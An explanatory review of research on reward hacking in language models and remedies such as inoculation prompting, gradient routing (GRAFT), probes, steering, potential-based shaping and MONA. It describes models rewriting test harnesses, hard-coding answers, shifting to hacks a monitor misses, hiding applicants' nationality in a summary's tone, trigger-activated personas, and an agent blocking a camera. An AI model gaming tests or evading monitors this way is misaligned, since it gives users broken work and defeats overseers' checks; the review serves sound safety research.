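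MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training after the model had learned to cheat, using human feedback and prompts that resembled normal chat. *Conditional misalignment* reports that misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agentic work, where the model uses tools and acts over many steps.

This is in effect displacement, because the training removed the misbehaviour that people were most likely to notice and left the misbehaviour in agentic work, though it created no more of it there. A developer who judged the model by talking to it would have concluded that the remedy had worked completely. The remaining misbehaviour was arguably more dangerous, because an agent can act on a bad goal as well as talk about it.

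Safety training on a wider range of tasks did better. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists it as one of three remedies that worked, along with inoculation prompting and preventing the cheating. But this training still has to include the situations in which the model would otherwise misbehave.

Inoculation prompting, which tells the model that cheating is allowed, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90% but did not eliminate it. The model still learned to cheat. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. The model cheated anyway, because cheating still earned reward, and it became far more misaligned than a model told that cheating was allowed.

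According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses inoculation in training Claude as a backstop, so that hacks that escape detection are less likely to lead to something worse. The company does not treat it as a replacement for fixing the rewards.

### Why would permission help?

MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns from human writing that people who cheat often do other bad things too. If training rewards the model for breaking the rules, it may come to behave like the sort of character who breaks rules. When the developer allows the cheating, a model that fools a test is following instructions, like a security tester who picks a lock at the owner's request. This would also explain the effect of strict warnings, because rewarding a model for cheating after forbidding it also rewards disobedience.

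Another explanation is that the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. Suppose a model hard-codes answers 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time when told to. Training it on hard-coded answers without the instruction requires a large change in its general behaviour. If the instruction is included, a small change is enough, and it can come from the model following that instruction more consistently. Training then has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction.

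Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this. They trained models to imitate fixed examples, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. In one experiment, every example was a programming problem with a solution that cheated by hard-coding. Without changing the solutions, they added an instruction to each problem, such as a request for code that passes only the given test. After training, they removed the instruction and tested the model on new problems. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. It may have learned useful things from the examples, such as how to format code, without learning to hard-code.

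They also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. Instructions that brought it out more strongly tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because inoculation also helped one model that had ignored requests to hard-code when tested before training.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that permission is essential. It replaced the instruction with a small set of extra parameters that already produced the unwanted behaviour, kept them fixed during training, and removed them afterwards. Across nine experiments, the basic version suppressed the behaviour better on average than an instruction did, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. Adding these parameters doesn't give the model permission, so the method's success fits better with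 the idea that the model has less to learn.

The wording of an instruction can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues got good results by telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. When they changed "behave" to "respond", most of the benefit disappeared. They also found early signs that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when asked to.

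### Does the cheating stop too?

In experiments with fixed examples, inoculation reduced the cheating itself once the researchers removed the instruction. *Countdown-Code* reports the same result for reinforcement learning on number puzzles, where two models cheated on nearly every attempt with the instruction and almost never without it.

*Steering RL Training* found much less protection. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in which the model could replace the function that ran the tests. Without any remedy, the trained model cheated on about 79% of test problems. When the researchers removed the inoculation instruction after training, some models cheated little, but others had learned the hack almost completely. The instruction that protected best also harmed the model's programming most. The researchers trained only three models for each instruction, too few for a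 reliable average when results vary this much.

In a forum post, Kohonen argues that developers should not use inoculation against reward hacking at all, because its purpose is to control what else a model learns from training. The method's design supports this distinction, since a model allowed to cheat during reinforcement learning still earns reward for cheating and so gets less practice at doing the task properly. If it cheats after deployment, its users get broken code even if it has no wider bad intentions.

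Recontextualization is meant to reduce the cheating as well. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. As *Conditional misalignment* describes it, the model first makes its attempts under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then swaps in an instruction that permits it and trains the model on the attempts as if it had made them under the new instruction.

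Suppose a model cheats in 60 of 100 attempts when it has permission and in 5 of 100 when told not to. Inoculation trains it on the batch with 60 cheats. Recontextualization trains it on the batch with 5, but pairs those attempts with an instruction that allows cheating. Training on the other 95 attempts then teaches the model to work honestly even when cheating is allowed.

The five remaining cheats may be harder to attribute to permission, however. The model produced them despite being told not to cheat, and its reasoning may show that it knew it was disobeying. Adding permission afterwards does not change that reasoning. With ordinary inoculation, the permission was there from the start and probably helped cause the cheat, so training can more easily associate the cheat with the permission.

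MacDiarmid and colleagues tried a related method. They added permission to cheat to finished attempts and trained a model to imitate them. The model still became misaligned, especially in agentic tests. This suggests that permission works less well when the developer adds it after the attempt, but it doesn't show how recontextualization would perform in reinforcement learning, because the model was only imitating stored attempts.

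### Misbehaviour behind a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, small reminders of the training data brought the misbehaviour back. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on poisonous fish recipes mixed with safe recipes for other dishes. The model answered ordinary questions normally but sometimes gave harmful answers to questions about the sea. In other experiments, the reminder was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, or a note that the request was for teaching materials.

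| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a reminder of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-related questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

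Dilution was the most misleading of these remedies. Even when 90% of its training examples contained insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them 25% of the time when asked to format its answer as code, which reminded it of the training data. Later training on good examples removed nearly all of the misbehaviour even with this reminder, although the model still misbehaved about ten times as often with the reminder as without it.

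Inoculation prompting produced even stronger triggers in some cases. One experiment used a small set of questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Earlier work had shown that a model trained on this data could adopt Hitler's identity when a prompt used the same answer format. A model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time in that format. The researchers trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave the name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent, but the rate was close to 100% when it was present. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases, apparently because it shared words with the original.

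These experiments differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably make inoculation look worse. Their models learned to imitate examples, often written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. After GPT-4.1 learned from false trivia answers written by another model, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the prompt included the training instruction. When it learned from its own false answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training examples also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout. The behavior they learned, cheating on a test, is also less closely linked with evil than impersonating Hitler.

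These results do not rule out triggers in models that developers have inoculated during reinforcement learning. The 75% to 90% reduction was measured in tests without the training instruction. Developers can also test the model with that instruction, but they cannot test every phrase that resembles it. This is a practical risk for coding assistants, since a user in a hurry may well ask one to just make the tests pass.

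Triggers may also explain some of the apparent success of inoculation that is credited to permission. If every training example contains the same unusual sentence, the model may learn to behave differently when that sentence is present, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by adding irrelevant sentences to the training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In some experiments, an irrelevant sentence also reduced the unwanted behaviour. When they reworded the inoculation instruction thousands of ways, so that the model could not rely on a fixed phrase, much of the protection often disappeared.

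The size of this effect varied between experiments, and Riché and Warncke could not say how much of the benefit it explains. Each of their results comes from a single training run on a fairly weak model. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions worked much worse than relevant ones, so an instruction's meaning seems to matter at least sometimes. Developers can check by training a comparison model with an irrelevant sentence and testing both models with their training prompts restored.

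### Does cheating always spread?

Inoculating a model against wider misbehaviour is useful only if cheating would otherwise cause that misbehaviour, and attempts to reproduce this effect have had mixed results. In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues reported results for four open models, two from the Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on contest programming problems with the same three hacks. All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the hacks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent.

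Most of the increase came from a few tests. In one, a model assisting a trading firm learns that its programme will expand if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it has the chance to invent a violation. One small Olmo model invented one in 65% of trials after training on documents about the hacks and then learning to cheat, but it did badly in few other tests. Some of the increase may not have come from cheating, because the same model also became somewhat more misaligned when it trained without loopholes.

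Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation, with one training run for each of six instructions. It brought no clear benefit, and the worst scores on two tests came from models that were told they could cheat. This is weak evidence against the method, because the runs used a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In other experiments that penalty seemed to reduce wider misbehaviour, so there may have been little for inoculation to prevent. Models trained with the penalty also tended to write reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheat, which could have hidden some misalignment from the tests.

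Yudelson and Ivanov found that the damage spread even less. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments without telling them about any hacks. Anthropic had reportedly struggled to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or hints, but both of these models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some tasks it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before training on tests of wider misbehaviour, including the six that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used.

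They then tried to cause misalignment by strictly forbidding cheating. GPT-OSS obeyed briefly, then went back to cheating, but it became no more misaligned in other ways. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that warnings make misalignment worse. But the ban was added only after the model had learned to cheat, and it never appeared in the model's reasoning, so it may have had little influence on what the model learned from each cheat.

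Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general character. Documents that describe reward hacking as a single kind of behaviour may make it easier for a model to connect cheating with other misconduct. But Anthropic also saw the wider misbehaviour when it used hints instead of documents, so documents are not essential. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models are not immune either, since both became broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code. A commenter on their post suggested testing the models with prompts from their training, in case they misbehaved only in response to those. Another said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by teaching models to reward hack had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published results make the effect look more common than it is.

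The clearest independent support for inoculation comes from Jose and Stastny, who trained five models in each condition. Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while models with permission also cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat. However, the experiment used only one base model and one environment, and the environment's instructions included hints about the hacks.

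They also tested whether a model could learn in advance that reward hacking is acceptable. A lasting belief would be more useful than an instruction, which protects only the training runs that include it. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and judged its own cheating more leniently.

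The documents did not protect the model. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation instruction. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model said about cheating but not the link between cheating and bad character, which it had learned from far more text. When they used documents to link reward hacking to a particular style of moral reasoning, the new link did shape the effects of later training. More of this training might work better. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution that includes a similar message about reward hacking. This experiment shows that a model's approval of that message when asked is poor evidence that the message will have the intended effect.

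## Can cheating be confined to part of a model and then removed?

Inoculation prompting ties cheating to an instruction, and similar phrases can bring the cheating back. Developers could instead try to store the cheating in particular parameters and delete those parameters after training. They can't do this with ordinary training, because each example can change parameters throughout the model, and nobody knows afterwards which ones cause a given behavior.

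Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing the parameters in advance. For each example, training computes a gradient, which determines how much to change each parameter and in which direction. Gradient routing sets parts of the gradient to zero so that chosen examples can change only chosen parameters. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories, directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. The model became worse at predicting such stories. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training, but it also made the model somewhat worse on other stories.

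They attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons predict forest stories well, they also help predict unlabelled ones, so the rest of the network has less to learn from those stories.

A reinforcement learning experiment also tested gradient routing, on a small grid where an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward could distinguish the diamond from the ghost only in some episodes, and the agent could tell which. With ordinary training, the agent avoided the ghost in those episodes and headed for nearby ghosts in the others. Gradient routing trained separate modules for reaching the diamond and reaching the ghost. With only the diamond module active, the agent had some success even when just 1% of squares had reliable labels during training.

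*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a refined version of the method to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia, which slowed training by 6%. In a separate test on stories in two languages, with models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted language leaked into the rest of the model as size increased. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) built modules of dangerous knowledge that a developer can switch on for trusted users. Anthropic has not tested these methods at frontier scale or used them in any Claude model, and warns that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

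### How GRAFT works

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to reward hacking in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning). They freeze an existing model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter is meant to learn the cheating. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. Each training step works as follows:

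1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the grader scores them as usual.
2. A monitor flags the attempts in which it recognises cheating.
3. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. With the forget adapter off, the model also practises in an "anchor" environment, ideally one where cheating is impossible. This practice updates only the retain adapter.

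After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

How strongly an attempt counts depends on its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of unflagged attempts at the same task) / (standard deviation of all rewards for that task)

Let L be the usual training loss, summed over a set of attempts and weighted by their advantages, and let N be the total number of attempts. The gradients for the two adapters are then:

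- Retain adapter: (1/N) × ∇[L(unflagged) + 0 × L(flagged) + L(anchor)]
- Forget adapter: (1/N) × ∇[L(unflagged) + 2 × L(flagged)]

Multiplying by 0 stops flagged cheating from training the retain adapter. Multiplying by 2 compensates by doubling the change to the other adapter. Without the doubling, a flagged cheat would change only one adapter while an equally rewarded unflagged cheat changed both, and the model would drift towards cheating that the monitor misses. The average leaves out flagged attempts because they tend to score higher, and including them would make most of the attempts that train the retain adapter count as below average.

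### What colour is a banana?

In the toy environment that rewards words of emphasis, "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed" each add 0.1 to the reward. The monitor detects the first three but misses "indeed". Suppose a model gives the four answers below to the same question. The last two columns, one for each adapter, show the answer's advantage (before division by the standard deviation) multiplied by its weight for that adapter.

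| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward with a penalty of 10 | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | No | 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | −8.9 | 0 | +0.10 |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | 1.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| A banana is actually green | 0.1 | Yes | −9.9 | 0 | −1.90 |

With the penalty, switching from "actually" to "indeed" raises the reward by 10, so the model learns to use the word that the monitor doesn't detect. With GRAFT, both words receive a reward of 1.1 and the same total push of 0.10. Avoiding detection doesn't raise the reward, because the monitor only affects where learning is stored.

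The table also shows a gap in this argument, because training pushes the retain adapter towards "indeed" and away from the plain answer. Removing the reason to fool the monitor is therefore not enough to keep unflagged cheating out of the deployed model, and the method's success depends on something else.

### How well it worked

The main test used the Countdown-Code puzzles and the same monitor whose penalties had led Qwen3-8B to switch from one hack to another. With both adapters on, up to 38% of the model's attempts used the one hack that this monitor recognised. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, cheating of all kinds fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more than it had at the start. These are averages over eight training runs.

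When both adapters learned from every attempt and the researchers then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time. Much of the reduction in cheating therefore came from routing. Inoculation prompting did worse than GRAFT on these puzzles but matched it when half of the puzzles offered no way to cheat.

Ward and colleagues also tried the trained model on ordinary programming problems. With both adapters on, it cheated on about 40% of them, mostly by hard-coding answers. That is impossible in the number puzzles, so the forget adapter had evidently learned something broader than one way of cheating. But in four of five further tests, with prompts less like those used in training, the model cheated about as often as the original one. Deleting the forget adapter reduced the 40% rate to 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%. On these problems, GRAFT removed the cheating that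 training had added but left most of the cheating the model did before training.

The six toy environments used SmolLM2, a model with only 135 million parameters. GRAFT left less cheating than any other method tested and never taught the model to favour hacks that the monitor missed, but models trained with it often did worse at the task itself than models trained with penalties. The monitor also affected part of the reward in these experiments. Suitable anchor environments were hard to design for such a weak model, so a fifth of all attempts used the original environment with a penalty for flagged cheating.

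In a larger test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to imitate fixed transcripts of stronger models doing coding tasks. Half of the transcripts contained cheating, and a fifth of the cheating transcripts were labelled for the forget adapter. The trained model was then given 99 new tasks and told to look for ways to pass without doing the work, and it cheated on none of them. The original model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained only on clean transcripts, and the version without routing cheated on about 80%.

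Zero out of 99 is consistent with a true cheating rate of about 3%, and each method had only one training run. The model may also have scored zero partly by disobeying the instruction to look for weaknesses in the test, which a developer may want it to follow. Without that instruction, nearly every method kept the cheating rate below about 5%, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method is best in normal use.

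### Why did unflagged hacks disappear too?

Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations:

- **Crowding out.** A model that already earns full reward from a flagged hack has little to gain from another one. On the number puzzles, unflagged hacks never became common, so the retain adapter had few to learn from.
- **Inoculation.** If the forget adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, training has less reason to change the retain adapter.
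- **Absorption.** An unflagged hack may strengthen features in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

Crowding out cannot explain the Qwen3-32B result, because the transcripts were fixed. It also cannot explain the results in the toy environments where unflagged hacks continued throughout training. The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled examples mostly changed the parameters set aside for them, but Ward and colleagues did not see as clear a separation in their toy environments.

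Each explanation suggests a way for GRAFT to fail. Crowding out should stop if an unflagged hack gets more reward than the flagged one. The other two explanations require unflagged hacks to resemble flagged ones closely enough for the forget adapter to cover both. In a toy addition environment, the researchers swapped the words that the monitor detected with those it missed, and the GRAFT-trained model then cheated about 60% of the time. The original monitor detected about four-fifths of the cheating that the model did before training, so the swapped monitor would have detected only about a fifth. The swap made little difference in two other environments, where the monitor still detected a substantial share of the cheating.

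Random misses did less harm. When Ward and colleagues made the monitor randomly overlook up to 90% of the hacks it could recognise, GRAFT still often reduced cheating substantially. This fits what Wong and colleagues found with penalties. A hack that a monitor misses at random looks just like the ones it flags, so the forget adapter can cover both. GRAFT's reinforcement learning tests used simple rules rather than AI judges as monitors, and the model completed each task in a single reply, so GRAFT's performance with realistic coding agents is unknown.

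Leaving the reward unchanged can also prevent the model from learning the task. In one version of a sorting task, the model attempted the hack on every prompt, even where the hack earned no reward, so the retain adapter had no honest attempts to learn from. Adding a penalty worked slightly better because it made honest sorting more worthwhile.

Developers may also struggle to find an anchor environment, one that resembles the real task but contains no loopholes. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier environments, which are simpler to check. Removing the anchor made no clear difference on the number puzzles, but in the toy environments it cut performance to near zero on two tasks and below the original model's level on a third.

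### Penalising an internal sign of cheating

Other researchers have looked for cheating in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. Cheating faded and then returned:

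1. For about ten training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but they included checks that their own solutions failed.
2. For the next 15 or so steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success.
3. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and cheating took over.

Wu and Tang call this a rebound, and it appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who checked at step 20 might have concluded that the cheating was disappearing. The models seem to have rebounded because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never rebounded, though Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

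To find an internal sign of cheating, they wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In each pair, one sentence described taking an illegitimate shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut direction". About 97% of the time, a randomly chosen attempt with cheating scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen attempt without it.

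Their method, advantage modification, lowers the reward of attempts that score above their group's average. If z is the number of standard deviations above average, the more effective version changes a reward r to:

r × (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A successful cheat received a reward of 3.5. At z = 1, setting α = 1 would reduce that to about 0.9, so cheating would still be rewarded, while α = 2 would reduce it to about −1.6. With α = 2, any attempt with an above-average score and a positive reward ends up with a negative reward, even if it was honest. Raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's cheating from 84% to 25%.

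The table compares this method with others. Wu and Tang measured cheating when the model could edit the tests and honest success when it couldn't.

| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: cheated | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests editable, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Shortcut direction blocked during attempts | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
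| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification (α = 2) | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage modification outperformed the AI judge and reduced cheating in two Qwen3 models from over 75% to under 20%. But protecting the tests during training worked far better on both measures. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is generally simpler and present the setting as a way to study cheating. Advantage modification would be useful mainly against loopholes that developers have not found.

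Advantage modification also puts a detector into the reward, which GRAFT is designed to avoid. When Wong and colleagues trained models against a probe, the models' internal activity shifted so that the probe missed more cheating. Wu and Tang report that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, where evading the detector brought no extra reward.

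### Steering a finished model

Steering changes a model's internal activity as it runs, without changing its parameters. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested steering on Qwen3.5-27B, using programming tasks with faulty tests that no honest solution can pass. They used 24 transcripts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates passages where it decides to cheat from passages where it declines.

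They applied it in two ways, addition and capping. Addition moves the activity by a fixed amount at every token of the model's reasoning. Capping subtracts max(0, p − τ) × v, where p is the activity's position along the direction v and τ is the limit, so it acts only when the activity has moved past the limit towards cheating. They also trained a separate direction to make sentences such as "I should not cheat here" more likely and the model's own cheating sentences less likely.

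| Method | Cheated on impossible tasks | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written instructions against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping (τ = −12) | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Adding the trained direction (strength 16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Each figure comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks. Even if the runs were independent, zero cheating runs out of 60 would be consistent with a true cheating rate of 5%. The rise in solved tasks from 75% to 82% could easily be chance, especially since it is the best result among several settings. Other settings lowered the solve rate, in one case to 63%.

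The drawbacks were clearer outside programming. On a set of written tasks with flawed grading criteria, steering cut cheating from 42% to 6% but raised the share of garbled or otherwise unusable answers from 4% to 11%. Weaker steering cut cheating to 12% and raised unusable answers to 6%. For these tasks, Meek and colleagues trained a new direction with different target sentences and adjusted the strength on 91 examples from the new domain.

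Written instructions worked almost as well as steering on the programming tasks and are much simpler. Meek and colleagues argue that instructions are more fragile. When the user added one sentence telling the model to ignore any rule that stopped it from passing the tests, the instructions lost most of their benefit. But they tried this attack only on the instructions, so the result does not show that steering would have resisted it better.

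Steering seems to work much better on a finished model than during training. When Wu and Tang blocked the shortcut direction during training, Phi-4-mini still learned to cheat 72% of the time, because cheating was still rewarded and training could work around the block. Meek and colleagues steered a model that was no longer being rewarded for anything. However, its parameters still contain the tendency to cheat, so the steering has to stay on whenever the model runs.

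Deleting parameters may be more durable. When Shilov and colleagues retrained their models on biology text, the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens to return, compared with 13 million for a method that suppresses knowledge after ordinary training. Cheating might return faster than biology knowledge, though, because a developer who continues reinforcement learning with the same flawed graders would be rewarding it again.

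## Which failures have been removed by design?

Rather than removing an agent's tendency to cheat, a few designs change the bonuses, the training algorithm or the agent's environment so that a defined class of cheating cannot benefit the agent, however long training continues.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Reinforcement learning is slow when an agent earns reward only at the end of a long task, so designers often add bonuses for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

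*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a simplified version. A bicycle moves between a few positions, with a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so each trip forward and back adds 1 to the total reward. The agent can always get more reward by making another trip before it finishes.

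Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The bicycle example has no discounting, so γ = 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses 3. These cancel, so a trip forward and back has a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

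The same cancellation happens on every route. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, up to s_T. Its discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. Every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

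The γ in the formula stops the agent from gaining reward by going in loops. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 3 and back again. The first move adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The second subtracts 3, but it comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.7 and cancels the gain. Without the γ in the formula, the first move would add 3, and the agent would have a net gain of 0.3 on every loop.

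Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The potential itself can be wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to help supply the potential, and keeps improving it during training. Bad estimates may slow learning, but they cannot make a bad policy optimal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) helps explain why by showing that, for several algorithms, adding such a bonus is equivalent to starting the agent with different guesses about each action's value, which experience can then correct.

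Potential-based shaping eliminates one class of failure, in which an agent earns more total reward by collecting progress bonuses than by doing the task. It does not fix faults in the original reward. If a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, its incentive to hard-code the answers is unchanged.

The guarantee also has conditions. If a task ends, the designer must set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise, an agent that finishes in a state of high potential keeps a bonus it should have lost. For example, an agent that runs out of time next to the goal would still be rewarded for having approached it. If a task never ends, the potential must stay within fixed limits so that discounting shrinks the leftover term to nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines when such guarantees still hold under modern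 training methods, such as reusing stored experience and rescaling rewards.

One attempt to extend the guarantee failed. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any bonus into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion can change which policy is best.

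### Approval instead of future reward

Potential-based shaping still lets an agent plan for rewards that arrive much later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive to do so. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the reward and neither is enough alone. The two kinds of training value an action differently:

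- **Ordinary reinforcement learning:** reward now + expected reward from all later steps
- **MONA:** reward now + an overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to take actions that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how much they covered. This grade counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

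Suppose simple and thorough tests both earn the full 0.1 for correctness, and the model's code would pass all of the simple tests but only half of the thorough ones. Over both steps, simple tests lead to a reward of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and thorough tests to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so ordinary training teaches the model to write simple tests. Under MONA, writing the tests earns 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making them easier.

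Given a problem about sorting a list, the model with ordinary training wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Both methods used the same rewards, but over ten runs the MONA models scored lower on their own tests and did better on separate, high-quality ones.

The second experiment tested a hack that a monitor could not detect. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

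With ordinary training, the model got around this limit by encoding the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor was meant to penalise mentions of nationality, but it almost never flagged these summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

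In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earned reward by pushing boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera and push in two boxes for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that agents did this 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. When Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the habit. MONA therefore stopped rewarding the hack, rather than only keeping agents from discovering it.

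### What MONA leaves in place

Under MONA, a model can still earn reward from hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could hard-code the expected outputs when it wrote its solution. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply, and any agent can try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

The failures MONA removes therefore depend on the size of a step. Blocking a camera and later exploiting the blocked view are separate steps if each step is a single command, but the whole scheme fits inside one step if a step is a full day of work. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make steps small enough to evaluate accurately, which may be difficult for very capable systems.

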